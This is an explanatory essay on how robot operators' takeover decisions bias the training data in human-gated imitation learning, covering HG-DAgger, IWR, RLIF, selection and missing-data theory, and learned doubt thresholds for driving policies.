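# How operators' judgment of risk selects the data that robots learn from

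## How human takeovers produce robot training data

Many robots learn part of their behavior from people who watch them work and take control when something seems to be going wrong. This person, called the operator, steers the robot out of trouble and hands control back, and a computer stores the movements as training data. Researchers have used the method to teach cars to weave between obstacles and robot arms to insert gears, pack coffee pods and pick tomatoes. The operator chooses which situations the data covers while the robot is working, based on how dangerous or unpromising each one looks, rather than following a list made in advance.

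A learned program called a *policy* controls such a robot. Many times a second, it uses what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes touch) to choose the next action.

### Demonstrations and drift

Training usually starts from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of an operator performing a whole task through the robot, with no policy in control. The work can be dull. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

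Every moment of the recording yields a pair: a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the operator chose there. Behavioral cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ until its actions land close to the operator's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2$$

The average is taken over the demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}$, and a skilled operator's states are mostly good ones, with the gripper centered over the pod or the car in its lane. The policy gets no practice outside the demonstrated states, but sooner or later a small error takes it there. If the gripper arrives a centimeter too far left, the camera image looks slightly different from anything in the data, so the next action is slightly worse and moves the robot further from the states it was trained on.

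*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a theorem on how bad this can get. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow like $T^2\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$, because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and may cause mistakes at every later step. For example, a 30-second task with 20 commands a second has $T=600$. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, the policy would average 0.06 mistakes per run if mistakes did no lasting harm, while the worst-case bound is 36.

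In many tasks, mistakes add less cost than in the worst case. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert acts from the next step on. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ now means the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. If the wrong action tilts a coffee pod, $u$ is small because an expert can right it, but $u$ is not small if the action drops a phone on the floor. Collecting data does little to change $u$, but meeting the condition on $\epsilon$ requires examples from the states that the policy reaches, including the bad ones.

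Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the current policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state along the way, adds the answers to all the earlier data, and retrains. This scales badly when the expert is a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that the 30-second task above would need 600 labels for every attempt, each a guess at what the arm should have done at that instant. People are poor at this kind of guessing because they steer by feeling how the machine responds, and they get no such response while labeling.

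### The gate

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) proposed a human-gated version of DAgger and tried it on a driving task. The policy drives until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The operator then takes sole control until handing it back. The act of taking control is a *takeover*, and the operator's recorded actions between a takeover and the return of control are a *correction*.

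Kelly and colleagues write the operator's decision as a *gate*, a function that answers yes or no for each state $x$:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\notin\mathcal{P}\\ 0 & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{P}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the permitted set, the states in which the operator lets the policy continue. At time $t$ in round $i$ the combined system takes the action

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi_H(x_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=1\\ \pi_{N_i}(o_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=0,\end{cases}$$

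with $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_{N_i}$ for the current policy, and the round adds these examples to the dataset:

$$\mathcal{D}_i=\{(o_t,\pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t)=1\}$$

In the formula above, a state contributes an example only where $g=1$, and $g$ depends on the operator's opinion of the state, not on whether the state was in fact dangerous.

The operator has access to the full state $x$, while the policy receives only an observation $o$ of it. So an operator may take over because of something the robot's sensors miss, and the policy then has to learn the response without that cue. Under the formula, an operator also always makes the same decision in a given state, which is a strong assumption about a person.

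### One round of training

In the experiments of Mandlekar and colleagues, one task was to thread a rod through a ring with a simulated arm, and the other was to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Each operator first recorded 30 demonstrations, enough to train a mediocre starting policy, and then watched that policy's attempts through a video stream in a web browser. When the arm got into difficulty, the operator held down a button on a smartphone and moved the phone to steer the arm, then gave control back once the arm was past the hard part. A round ended when the corrections came to about a third as many steps as the original demonstrations. The team then retrained the policy and used it in the next round, for three rounds in all.

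Other groups use variations of this loop. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that trains a new policy on all the data gathered so far while the previous policy performs the task and collects more. *ALOE* (2026) applies the loop to $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The operator takes over when the robot is about to make a mistake, such as dropping the phone it is handling. If the policy fails outright, the operator resets the scene to the failed state and demonstrates how to recover from it. Takeovers are frequent in the early rounds and become rarer as the policy improves.

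Operators usually take over after something has started to go wrong, so the data show how to recover from errors but not how to avoid them. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a fix for a many-jointed robot hand. The system stores the last five seconds of robot states. When an operator expects a failure, they pick a point in that window, the robot returns to it, and the correction starts from a state before the error compounded. The operator therefore has to judge when the trouble started as well as whether there is any.

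### What the log contains

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) describes the usual record, which lists the observation, the robot's action, the human's action, and a takeover flag of 1 or 0 for each time step. In most rows of a typical log, the flag is 0 and the human action is blank. In the correction data, where the flag is 1, the operator's command went to the motors, so the robot's action is what the policy would have done.

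Such a log does not include the operator's reason for taking over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of techniques for robots and other physical systems, recommends that developers store the reason for each takeover along with its start, its end and what happened next. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that developers can count the same takeover as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of autonomy. If a task succeeds after the operator rescues it, developers should not credit the success to the policy's actions before the rescue.

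In practice, the zeros are harder to interpret. A 0 may mean that the operator looked at the state and approved, had not noticed anything yet, or had noticed a problem and was reaching for the button. The log records all three cases the same way, and training methods differ mostly in what they assume about them.

### Three uses of the same log

The most cautious choice is to train only on the corrections and the initial demonstrations, and discard the policy's own steps. HG-DAgger does this, and the open-source toolkit in RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka* offers it for a real arm as "expert-only save mode". This keeps the policy from imitating its own mistakes, but it also removes the record of what the policy was doing acceptably. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the policy can then change considerably between rounds and begin to fail in new places, where nobody has corrected it.

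Their alternative, intervention weighted regression (IWR), also imitates the uncorrected robot steps but gives them less weight by drawing half of each training batch from corrections and half from everything else. For Sirius, Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds to react, roughly 15 robot actions, so they treat the 15 steps before every takeover as suspect and give them a weight of zero. Corrections again make up half of the training samples, demonstrations keep the same share as in the log, and ordinary robot steps fill the remainder. A step of class $c$ gets the weight $w=P^*(c)/P(c)$, the class's intended share of training divided by its actual share of the log.

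An invented log of 1,000 steps with four takeovers illustrates the difference. The percentages are each kind of step's share of the training samples.

| Kind of step | Steps in log | Corrections only | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 300 | 75% | 16.7% | 30% |
| Policy acting, no takeover imminent | 540 | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Policy acting, last 15 steps before a takeover | 60 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
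| Correction | 100 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Under Sirius, each correction step here counts 13.5 times as much as an ordinary policy step. One decision to press the button therefore considerably affects what the robot learns, and it also removes the preceding two seconds from training.

The weighting seems to help. On the threading task, the starting policy of Mandlekar and colleagues succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. Training only on the corrections raised this to 75.3%, about the same as spending the equivalent effort on more full demonstrations (76.7%), while IWR reached 87.3%. On the coffee task, averaged over three operators, corrections-only training reached 69.6% and IWR 87.5%. IWR did nearly as well when the team ran it on the logs gathered by the corrections-only method (87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee), so most of the advantage came from how it used the log. These experiments measure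 how the log affects the policy, but they do not examine why the operators took over when they did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work. Each of their tasks had a single operator, and they list that person's "level of risk tolerance" among the things that could bias the results.

A third approach penalizes the policy for what it did just before a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and steps without one earn 0, so the policy learns to avoid situations that make people take over. The paper's motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to avoid getting so close to a collision. With *RLIF*, the operator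 no longer has to act well, and in simulation the method did two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants. It does depend on when the operator takes over, because it assumes that takeovers are more likely when the policy acts badly. The simulated operator takes over with a probability of around 0.95 when the policy's action falls short of a better one by more than a margin $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ represents a less tolerant operator, and the policy learns to avoid takeovers by whichever operator it trains with.

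Li and colleagues object to imitating any old robot actions, because an action can be poor without provoking a takeover. Their method has later versions of the policy propose new actions for the uncorrected steps, then trains loosely toward the proposals those versions agree on. On a real tomato-picking task, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a method that learned from the same corrections without the relabeled steps. This is decent evidence that a flag of 0, meaning no takeover, is only a weak sign that an action was good.

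### Takeovers in current robot models

Larger models and datasets have not made human takeovers unnecessary. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with the same main title as the one above, covers takeovers in several recent training systems. HIL-SERL starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and adds takeovers during reinforcement learning on real robots. Its mean success rate was 100%, against 49.7% for an imitation baseline. In another system, sixteen two-armed robots stream their own attempts and their operators' corrections into a shared store. This system scored 0.95 across eight real tasks, against 0.76 for supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison is between whole workflows, so it does not show how much the corrections contributed.

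The survey also covers $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, its own experience and expert takeovers. Physical Intelligence gives a long-standing reason for using takeovers: a policy that just copies what it did before will keep making the same mistakes, so an expert has to show it how to fix them.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behavior, divides takeover methods by who or what decides when a human should step in. In human-gated learning, the operator alone decides when to take over, while in robot-gated learning, the robot or another program decides when to ask for a correction. Both methods produce the same kind of log, with the same column of ones and zeros, which does not record who or what decided that a state deserved a correction.

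## Which states a takeover decision leaves out of the data

A takeover requires three things. The operator has to be paying attention, the state has to look risky, and the risk has to exceed what this operator will accept. Let $m(s)$ be the chance that the operator is attending when the robot reaches state $s$, $r(s)$ the perceived risk there, and $\tau$ the operator's takeover threshold. The chance of a takeover is then

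$$p(s)=m(s)\cdot\Pr\big[r(s)>\tau\big]$$

This formula is only an illustration and leaves out a lot. For instance, a tired operator probably also misjudges risk. The risk term is a probability because the same state can look worse at some times than at others. If an operator is watching 90% of the time and judges a certain state too risky 70% of the times they see it, the chance of a takeover there is 63%. The gate of Kelly and colleagues is the special case in which the operator always attends and always judges a state the same way, so $p(s)$ is either 0 or 1.

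Other models fill in parts of this formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person would probably step in, and would be less likely to if the jar were plastic. The person also has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. If $a$ is the action that the operator would take, the model gives

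$$\Pr(\text{takeover}\mid a,s)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the long-run value of an action, $\hat\pi$ is the operator's expectation of the robot, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A bad action does less harm with a plastic jar, so the gap in value shrinks and takeovers become rarer. The model has no term for attention. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough, but that inference is wrong whenever the operator was looking elsewhere.

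*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models an operator who takes over when the policy's errors over the last $w$ steps add up to more than $\alpha$. A focused operator has a low $\alpha$ and a distracted one has a high $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ combines attention and tolerance, which it may be better to model separately. People supervising the simulated robots sometimes failed to react in time, and at other times saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the policy would recover. Failing to react depends on $m$ and waiting depends on $\tau$, but both leave a row of zeros in the log.

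### Visits and takeovers

The chance of a takeover does not by itself determine how many corrections a state gets, because the policy also has to go there. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, write the overall takeover rate as the average of the takeover chance over the states and actions that the policy visits. If $d(s)$ is the share of time that the robot spends in state $s$ under the policy's control, it follows that the share of takeovers that begin in $s$ is

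$$q(s)=\frac{d(s)\,p(s)}{\sum_{s'}d(s')\,p(s')}$$

A state that the policy visits 1,000 times, with a 1% chance of takeover on each visit, gets about 10 corrections. So does a state that it visits 10 times with a takeover every time. The two look equally well covered if only corrections are counted, but the operator let the robot continue about 990 times in the first state and never in the second.

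The formula covers only the states in which takeovers begin. The operator's steering, without input from the policy, determines which states the robot visits during the rest of each correction.

Because $d(s)$ changes as the policy learns, the number of corrections changes even if the operator's judgment stays the same. Kelly and colleagues planned to collect 2,000 new action labels in each of five training rounds. The last round produced fewer because by then the policy was avoiding the unsafe regions without help.

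### Uncorrected passes and unvisited states

An earlier takeover also affects $d(s)$. Suppose that the policy, left alone, would pass through states $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on. If the operator's decisions in successive states are independent, the chance that the first takeover comes at $s_t$ is

$$p(s_t)\prod_{j<t}\big(1-p(s_j)\big)$$

A state can therefore lack corrections because $p(s_t)$ is low, so the robot passes through it and nobody steps in (an uncorrected pass). It can also lack them because the product is low, so an operator nearly always takes over before the robot reaches it. The state is then unvisited, even if the operator would have found it very alarming.

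When an operator lets the robot pass through a state without correcting it, the log still records an observation and the robot's action, which a method like that of Li and colleagues can relabel with a newly proposed action. If the robot never visits a state, there is no record to relabel. Kelly and colleagues expect operators to leave such gaps where they matter most, since an expert tends to steer data collection away from riskier regions when possible. They expect the policy to do badly in those regions because it has few examples from them and because the regions are probably more dangerous to begin with.

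Training can leave more states out of the data by teaching the policy to avoid them. Pronovost and colleagues simulated a lunar lander with an emergency stop that triggered when the craft descended too quickly near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF, which penalizes provoking takeovers, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. This avoids every takeover, but the lander never lands, so its runs contain no examples of the final descent.

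### Four operators and a glass

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm carries a glass toward the edge of a table 100 times, and the glass would fall every time if nobody stepped in. An operator who takes over moves the glass back toward the middle of the table.

- Operator A takes over when the glass is 12 cm from the edge.
- Operator B takes over at 4 cm.
- Operator C also uses 12 cm, but looks away for the whole of 20 approaches.
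- Operator D watches every approach and does not recognize that the glass is in danger.

| Operator | Corrections | Uncorrected passes at 12 cm | Uncorrected passes at 4 cm | Approaches that never reach 4 cm | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, from 12 cm | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100, from 4 cm | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 80, from 12 cm | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

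A and B both prevent every fall with 100 corrections, so they look equally good in a summary of the session. But A's data include no examples of a glass 4 cm from the edge. If someone bumps the arm after training and the glass ends up there, the policy has to extrapolate from corrections that began 12 cm from the edge. That might work, since the right response is still to pull the glass back, but it might fail if the arm has to brake more sharply at 4 cm than it did at 12 cm.

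B's data cover 4 cm, but they also include 100 stretches in which the robot carried the glass from 12 cm to 4 cm and B did not intervene. How much these stretches harm the policy depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues give no weight to the last 15 robot steps before a takeover, which take about two seconds. If the arm moves at 4 cm per second, this removes the whole stretch. At 2 cm per second, it removes only the second half, and the policy still trains on carrying the glass from 12 cm to 8 cm.

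Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot that veers off its path. If the expert takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but may not learn to avoid veering. In their simulations, delayed takeovers trained the policy less effectively overall than prompt ones, even though the extra variety might have made it more robust.

C's lapses are worse for this kind of filtering. No takeover follows them, so a rule that discards the steps before a takeover leaves all 20 of those approaches in the training data, right up to the edge. D's log contains 100 such approaches. Unless the log also records that the glasses fell, D's zeros look the same as those of an operator who watched a safe robot.

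Operators can also change their threshold during a session. Suppose one person takes over at 12 cm in the morning and at 4 cm in the afternoon. An afternoon takeover is good evidence that the situation was worse than anything this person let pass in the morning. But a morning takeover does not show that the situation was worse than an uncorrected pass at 8 cm in the afternoon, which was in fact the worse of the two. Zhu and colleagues therefore rank a stretch that ended in a takeover as worse than an uncorrected stretch only if the operator tolerated the same or less risk during the uncorrected stretch. Logs do not usually record the threshold, so the researchers ask the operator about it afterwards.

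### When missing corrections are missing at random

In takeover data, the missing value is the action the operator would have taken in a state where they did not take over. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made values go missing. The central condition is that the data are "missing at random".

The phrase has a technical meaning. Let $y$ stand for a complete set of data, $\tilde{y}$ for the values that really occurred, $\tilde{m}$ for the pattern of gaps in them, and $g_\phi(\tilde{m}\mid y)$ for the probability of that pattern under a model with parameters $\phi$. As Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, restate the definition, the data are missing at random if, for every $\phi$,

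$$g_\phi(\tilde{m}\mid y)=g_\phi(\tilde{m}\mid \tilde{y})\quad\text{for all } y \text{ that agree with } \tilde{y} \text{ on the observed entries.}$$

Rubin's condition is that, given the observed values, the chance of this pattern of gaps would be the same whatever the missing values were. The gaps can still depend heavily on things the analyst has recorded. Rubin applied the condition only to the pattern that occurred, whereas most later writers apply it to every pattern that could have occurred. A developer who plans to keep collecting data with the same operators probably needs the stronger version.

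A textbook section, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains the usual three categories with a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the readings are missing completely at random, because every object had the same chance of losing its reading. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and someone wrote down the surface, the readings are missing at random. If it fails more often for heavy objects, they are missing not at random, since whether a weight is missing depends on the weight itself. (Seaman and colleagues point out that Rubin's 1976 paper did not use the term "missing completely at random", which came later.)

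Takeover data are almost never missing completely at random, because operators are there to step in at some states and not others. The data could still be missing at random. Operators A and B decide by distance from the edge, so if the robot's camera shows that distance, nothing unrecorded affects which data are missing. The corrections at 12 cm are then a fair sample of what A would do at 12 cm, but A's data lack coverage closer to the edge.

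The condition fails when an operator reacts to something outside the log, such as a cue that the robot's sensors miss. Suppose an operator takes over at 12 cm if the glass is full and at 4 cm if it is empty, and the robot's camera images do not show which it is. The operator has to move a full glass slowly to avoid spilling, but can move an empty one quickly. Every correction that begins at 12 cm is then slow, and a policy trained on these corrections will also move slowly at 12 cm when the glass is empty. The log does not show that corrections from 12 cm with an empty glass are missing.

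Whether an operator takes over can also depend directly on the action they have in mind, which is recorded only if they take over. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, an operator is more likely to take over when that action is much better than the robot's. For example, suppose the operator's two possible actions in some state have values of 1 and 0, the robot's action has an expected value of 0, and the effort of taking over is 0.5. The model treats the operator as a slightly noisy expert, who would intend the better action 73% of the time. But the chance of a takeover is 69% when the operator intends the better action and 31% otherwise, so the better action makes up 86% of the logged corrections. The data are missing not at random, which helps here because the better action is overrepresented in the policy's training data. There is no reason to expect the same benefit when the bias comes from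 fear, habit or a cue that the robot cannot sense.

The standard econometric remedy for samples selected in this way treats the bias as a missing term in the regression. The analyst first models which cases enter the sample, uses that model to estimate the missing term, and then fits the regression with the term included. *MILE* does something similar by training a model of the operator's expectations together with the policy, so that the timing of takeovers informs both. Both approaches depend on how well they model the selection, and a model that omits the operator's attention will count C's lapses as approval.

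### The selective-labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied a version of this problem in which a human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants bail. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and judges may have relied on information missing from the data. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty of evaluating a new system on data that people gathered under the system they want to improve.

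De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) state in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained only on cases with visible outcomes estimates $P(Y\mid X, D=1)$, while its users want $P(Y\mid X)$. Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ the recorded facts and $D=1$ a decision that makes the outcome visible.

The log records the operator's action only if the operator takes over, and the outcome the policy reaches by itself only if the operator doesn't. In the glass example, every approach would have ended in a fall, but only by assumption. If the arm would instead always have stopped safely at 10 cm, operator A would still have taken over at 12 cm. A's log would be identical, so nobody could tell from it that all 100 takeovers were unneeded.

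Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem by using differences in how readily judges release people. Similarly, a more tolerant operator lets a robot reach states that a stricter one never allows, which is one reason to consider pooling data from different operators.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take another approach, which is to treat a decision as correct where experts almost always agree on it and add it to the data as if it were an observed outcome. They tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. These records show the later outcome only if a call worker decided to investigate. Adding the experts' decisions made no difference to overall performance on the real data, apparently because workers confidently screened out only a small number of calls. The researchers then altered the data so that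 workers confidently screened out far more calls. A model trained only on the observed outcomes did very poorly on part of this task, but the failure was visible only when the test data included the screened-out cases.

The matching assumption for robots would be that a policy is doing fine in any state where operators consistently let it continue. This seems reasonable for most of what a competent operator watches. It fails for operator D, who is perfectly consistent, and whose 100 approaches would all enter the data as approved ways to carry a glass off a table. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge the risk that consistency comes from shared misconceptions, and leave it to future work. The test result also shows that a developer who tests a policy only in states where operators made corrections can miss a blind spot completely.

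### What reweighting can repair

The usual statistical repair for uneven selection is inverse probability weighting. Each example gets a weight of one divided by its chance of entering the data. Since corrections occur in proportion to $d(s)\,p(s)$, a weight of $1/p(s)$ cancels the operator's part:

$$d(s)\,p(s)\cdot\frac{1}{p(s)}=d(s)$$

This weighting works for operator C. At 12 cm, C corrects 80 of 100 approaches, so the chance of a takeover is 0.8 and each correction gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 80 corrections then count as much as A's 100 relative to the rest of the training data.

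This is right only if C's lapses are random. Suppose 40 of the approaches are fast and 60 are slow, and all 20 lapses fall on fast ones. Weighting every correction by 1.25 would make the data count as 25 fast corrections and 75 slow ones. If the log includes speed, a developer can restore the true mix of 40 and 60 by giving the 20 fast corrections a weight of 2 and the 60 slow ones a weight of 1. Without speed in the log, no weights based on it can restore that mix. De-Arteaga and colleagues attach the same condition to their own use of the method, which is generally not valid if people selected cases using unrecorded facts that also predict the answer.

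To estimate $p(s)$, a developer also needs the robot's uncorrected steps. Some training setups save only the human's actions, which for C would discard the 20 passes that show how often C missed something. The remaining 80 corrections could as easily have come from an operator who watched 80 approaches and missed none. Even with the full log, a rate of 0.8 might mean that C looked away a fifth of the time, or that C watched throughout and judged a fifth of the approaches acceptable. The missing corrections are likely to be random only if C looked away.

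The weights that robot-learning methods already use do not account for how often operators intervene in each state. *TRANSIC* (2024), a paper on using human corrections to move policies from simulation to real robots, describes intervention weighted regression, which multiplies all human steps by the same number, the ratio of robot steps to human steps in the log. A correction therefore gets the same weight whether it comes from a state where the operator nearly always steps in or one where they rarely do.

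Inverse weighting becomes unreliable well before the chance of a takeover reaches zero. If an operator steps in at some state once in 100 visits on average, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent visits will produce no correction. If they produce one, it gets a weight of 100, so it represents every visit even if the operator made it clumsily.

The method doesn't work when the chance of a takeover is 0. Operator D's chance is 0 at every distance, so the weight would be 1/0, and there are no corrections to apply it to. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the method's assumption that every case has some chance of getting a label is rarely reasonable under selective labels. A model has to extrapolate to cases that never get a label, and it may do so wrongly.

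Operator A's gap at 4 cm has a different cause. A would take over if the glass got there, so $p$ is 1, but A always steps in earlier, so $d$ is 0. Dividing by $p$ restores only the states that the robot visits under A's supervision, and a policy running without A may visit others. Filling this gap requires new data. A developer could start the arm with the glass at 4 cm and have A correct it from there, as some teams do when they reset a scene to a failed state and record a recovery. Doing the same with operator D would add nothing, because D would still let the glass fall.

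## A driver's sense of danger as a learned threshold

In the glass example, each operator's takeover threshold was a known distance from the edge of the table. Real operators usually can't give theirs as a number. In their HG-DAgger study, Kelly and colleagues tried to infer one from a driver's takeovers. They logged the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, then averaged some of those readings to get a limit that a computer could apply later without a driver present. An older algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, set its limit at three times the average distance between neighboring data points, a rule of thumb that wasn't based on anyone's sense of danger.

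### The permitted set and the doubt measure

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) defined a permitted set as the states in which an automatic rule lets the policy act. The rule required the policy's action to be close to the expert's and the policy to be confident. They measured confidence by training several neural networks on the same task and calculating the variance of the networks' proposed actions, which they called *doubt*. They had no method for deciding how much doubt was too much.

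Kelly and colleagues kept the doubt measure but let a person make the decision, so the permitted set became the safe states "as judged by the human expert". The driver's judgment still selected the training examples, and now it also set the limit on doubt.

In the driving task, each network proposes a steering angle and a speed. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of these two proposals across the networks, the doubt for an observation $o$ is

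$$d(o)=\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2}$$

Variances of 0.03 and 0.04, for example, give a doubt of 0.05. Networks trained on the same examples tend to agree near those examples and disagree elsewhere, so doubt is high where there are few examples. Menda and colleagues checked this on a simulated pendulum and found that the low-doubt states clustered around the labeled ones.

Let $\mathcal{I}_1,\dots,\mathcal{I}_N$ be the doubts at the driver's $N$ takeovers, in the order in which they happened. The doubt threshold, written $\tau_d$ here to keep it apart from the operator's own threshold $\tau$, is the mean of the last quarter:

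$$\tau_d=\frac{4}{N}\sum_{i>0.75N}\mathcal{I}_i$$

The estimated permitted set is then every state whose doubt is no higher than $\tau_d$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{P}}=\{x \mid d(o)\le\tau_d\}$$

The last quarter means the most recent takeovers, not the ones with the highest doubt. Kelly and colleagues wanted enough takeovers to average, from policies that resembled the finished one. Suppose five rounds of training produce 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 takeovers. The last quarter is 25 takeovers, with all 20 from the last two rounds and 5 from the third. None comes from the finished policy, because the policy is retrained after the last takeover. The finished policy is trained on more data, so its doubt is probably lower overall, which would make a threshold based on earlier policies slightly lenient.

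### Weaving between parked cars

The car had to weave between stationary cars on a one-way road with two lanes, each 3 meters wide. In training, the stationary cars were about 30 meters apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, its distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane.

The driver supplied 10,000 action labels by driving normally before the five rounds of corrections. On eight random obstacle layouts in simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than policies trained with DAgger or behavioral cloning.

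To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy in simulated states on both sides of it. They drew both groups from the same range of positions, headings and speeds so that the group beyond the threshold would not consist of absurdly dangerous states.

| Where the policy started | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
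| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent for starts outside the set, about one every 130 meters instead of every 1,650. Departures were 20 times as frequent.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues give rates without counts, and the two identical rates inside the set may rest on a handful of events. The printed limits on the starting states also seem implausible. They put the nearest car in both lanes less than 8 meters ahead, which the training layouts would not allow, and they let the policy's car start up to 6 meters to either side of the median on a road 6 meters wide. If some starts were off the road, they would widen the gap, because the policy would begin in a dangerous position that the driver's data hardly covered.

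Comparing the two sides also can't show that $\tau_d$ is a better threshold than other values. To test this, Kelly and colleagues used the policy trained on a real car and divided the area around the car into small cells. They used doubt to label each cell as permitted or not, then compared the labels with a map of free and occupied space. A cell counted as occupied if it was off the road or inside another car. Across 40 random layouts for each candidate threshold, the threshold learned from takeovers was close to the best on all their measures. In their illustrated example, raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it marked safe areas as dangerous.

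This is the strongest result in the study because the map did not depend on the driver's opinion. The driver never specified an acceptable level of doubt and had no reason to know the actual level, yet the limit derived from the takeovers was nearly right. The map is an imperfect standard, though, because a car can be in free space and already be certain to crash, as Kelly and colleagues point out.

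### The car and the driver

The test on the real car was small. Each policy drove five fixed layouts, and the results cover the first 5,000 samples for each. The human-gated policy had no collisions or road departures. DAgger had one of each, and behavioral cloning had one collision and six departures. The human-gated policy's steering was 21.1% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

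Kelly and colleagues warn that the limited data weaken the statistical significance, and they see the result as a reason for further testing on real vehicles. Judging by the reported rates, the other two policies each drove about a kilometer. If the human-gated policy drove about as far, its zero collisions are compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometer (the usual 95% bound for zero events), so the single collision under each of the other policies is very weak evidence of a difference. The six departures under behavioral cloning are harder to attribute to chance, unless most of them came from one bad stretch.

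The parked cars in this test were simulated too. One person sat in the vehicle as a safety driver, while "another human driver" watched the simulated road and took over by turning a second steering wheel. A late takeover would have caused only a simulated collision. People might take over at a different point if the cars were real, but the study did not compare the two conditions.

The paper also does not state how many people supplied the takeovers. It refers throughout to "the expert", which suggests one person, or perhaps one in simulation and one for the car. So the case for the method is that one person's judgment, never put into words, yielded a threshold that matched the layout of the road. That is a real achievement, but another driver's takeovers might yield a quite different threshold.

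### What the takeover log leaves out

The threshold is an average over takeovers, so a hazard that prompts no takeover has no effect on it. Suppose the last quarter of a log records takeovers at doubts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.35. If the driver also overlooked a hazard at a doubt of 0.1, a takeover there would have lowered the threshold to 0.30. Without that takeover, the permitted set is larger, and it includes the overlooked hazard.

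Using the average as the threshold also contradicts some of the driver's decisions. In this log, two of the four takeovers happened at doubts below 0.35, so the estimated permitted set would include states like the ones where the driver stepped in. Using the lowest entry, 0.2, would flag all four takeovers but also more harmless states.

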